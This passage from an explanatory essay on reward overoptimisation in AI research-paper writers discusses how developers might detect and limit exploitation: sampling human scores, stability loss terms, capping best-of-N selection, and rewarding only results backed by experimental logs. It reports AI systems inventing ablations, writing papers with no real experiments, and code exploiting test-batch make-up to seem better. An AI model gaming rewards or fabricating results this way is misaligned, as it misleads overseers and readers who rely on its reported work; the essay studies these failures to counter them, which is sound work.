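Collecting those judgements for every paper in a training round would take the three experts more than a year, even with one reading per paper. A round produces three drafts for each of a third of the 4,152 reference lists, or about 4,150 papers, and the experts gave 60 readings in a week. A developer could instead ask people to score a sample, concentrating on the papers with the highest rewards, where exploitation is most likely to appear.

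### Limits on training and selection

A developer can also limit how far training changes the writer. Many preference-training methods compare the writer with a frozen earlier copy, which discourages large changes. SimPO omits that copy to save memory, so Weng and colleagues rely on the second term in their loss for stability instead. When they removed that term, the average score fell from 5.36 to 4.91, below the 5.12 of the writer without preference training. The share of papers that CycleReviewer accepted fell from 35% to 12%, and the text became repetitive, with significant errors.

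This is good evidence that the term prevents a breakdown, but not that it prevents overoptimisation. The developers could see the breakdown because it lowered the scores CycleReviewer gave, but they would need an outside measure to detect overoptimisation.

Selection needs a similar limit. Weng and colleagues report CycleReviewer's scores for the best of 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 drafts, and the scores rise with each increase. The human evaluation, however, covers only papers selected from 100 drafts. Blind readers could score the papers selected from each number of drafts. Their scores would show whether the later gains reflected better papers and when generating more drafts stopped being worthwhile.

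### Rewards that depend on results

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* lists Posterior-GRPO, which trains models to write code and rewards good reasoning only when the code runs successfully. A model therefore can't earn that reward by persuasively explaining a program that fails.

A similar rule for papers could give the writer the reviewer's score only if every number in the paper matched the experimental logs. CycleResearcher's training papers would all have failed, because there were no experiments to log. The rule would remove the incentive to invent ablations, a behavior Miyai and colleagues observed, but the writer could still choose misleading experiments or overstate what the results meant.

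Real results can also be due to chance. In Miyai and colleagues' system, the stage that improves a new method allows up to 50 attempts and ends when a working version beats the original. If every attempt were a useless change with an independent 5% chance of appearing to beat the original, at least one of 50 would appear to do so 92% of the time. Rerunning the winner with new random starting points would expose most of these. It wouldn't expose the code that exploited the make-up of the test batches, because that trick works every time the same test program runs.
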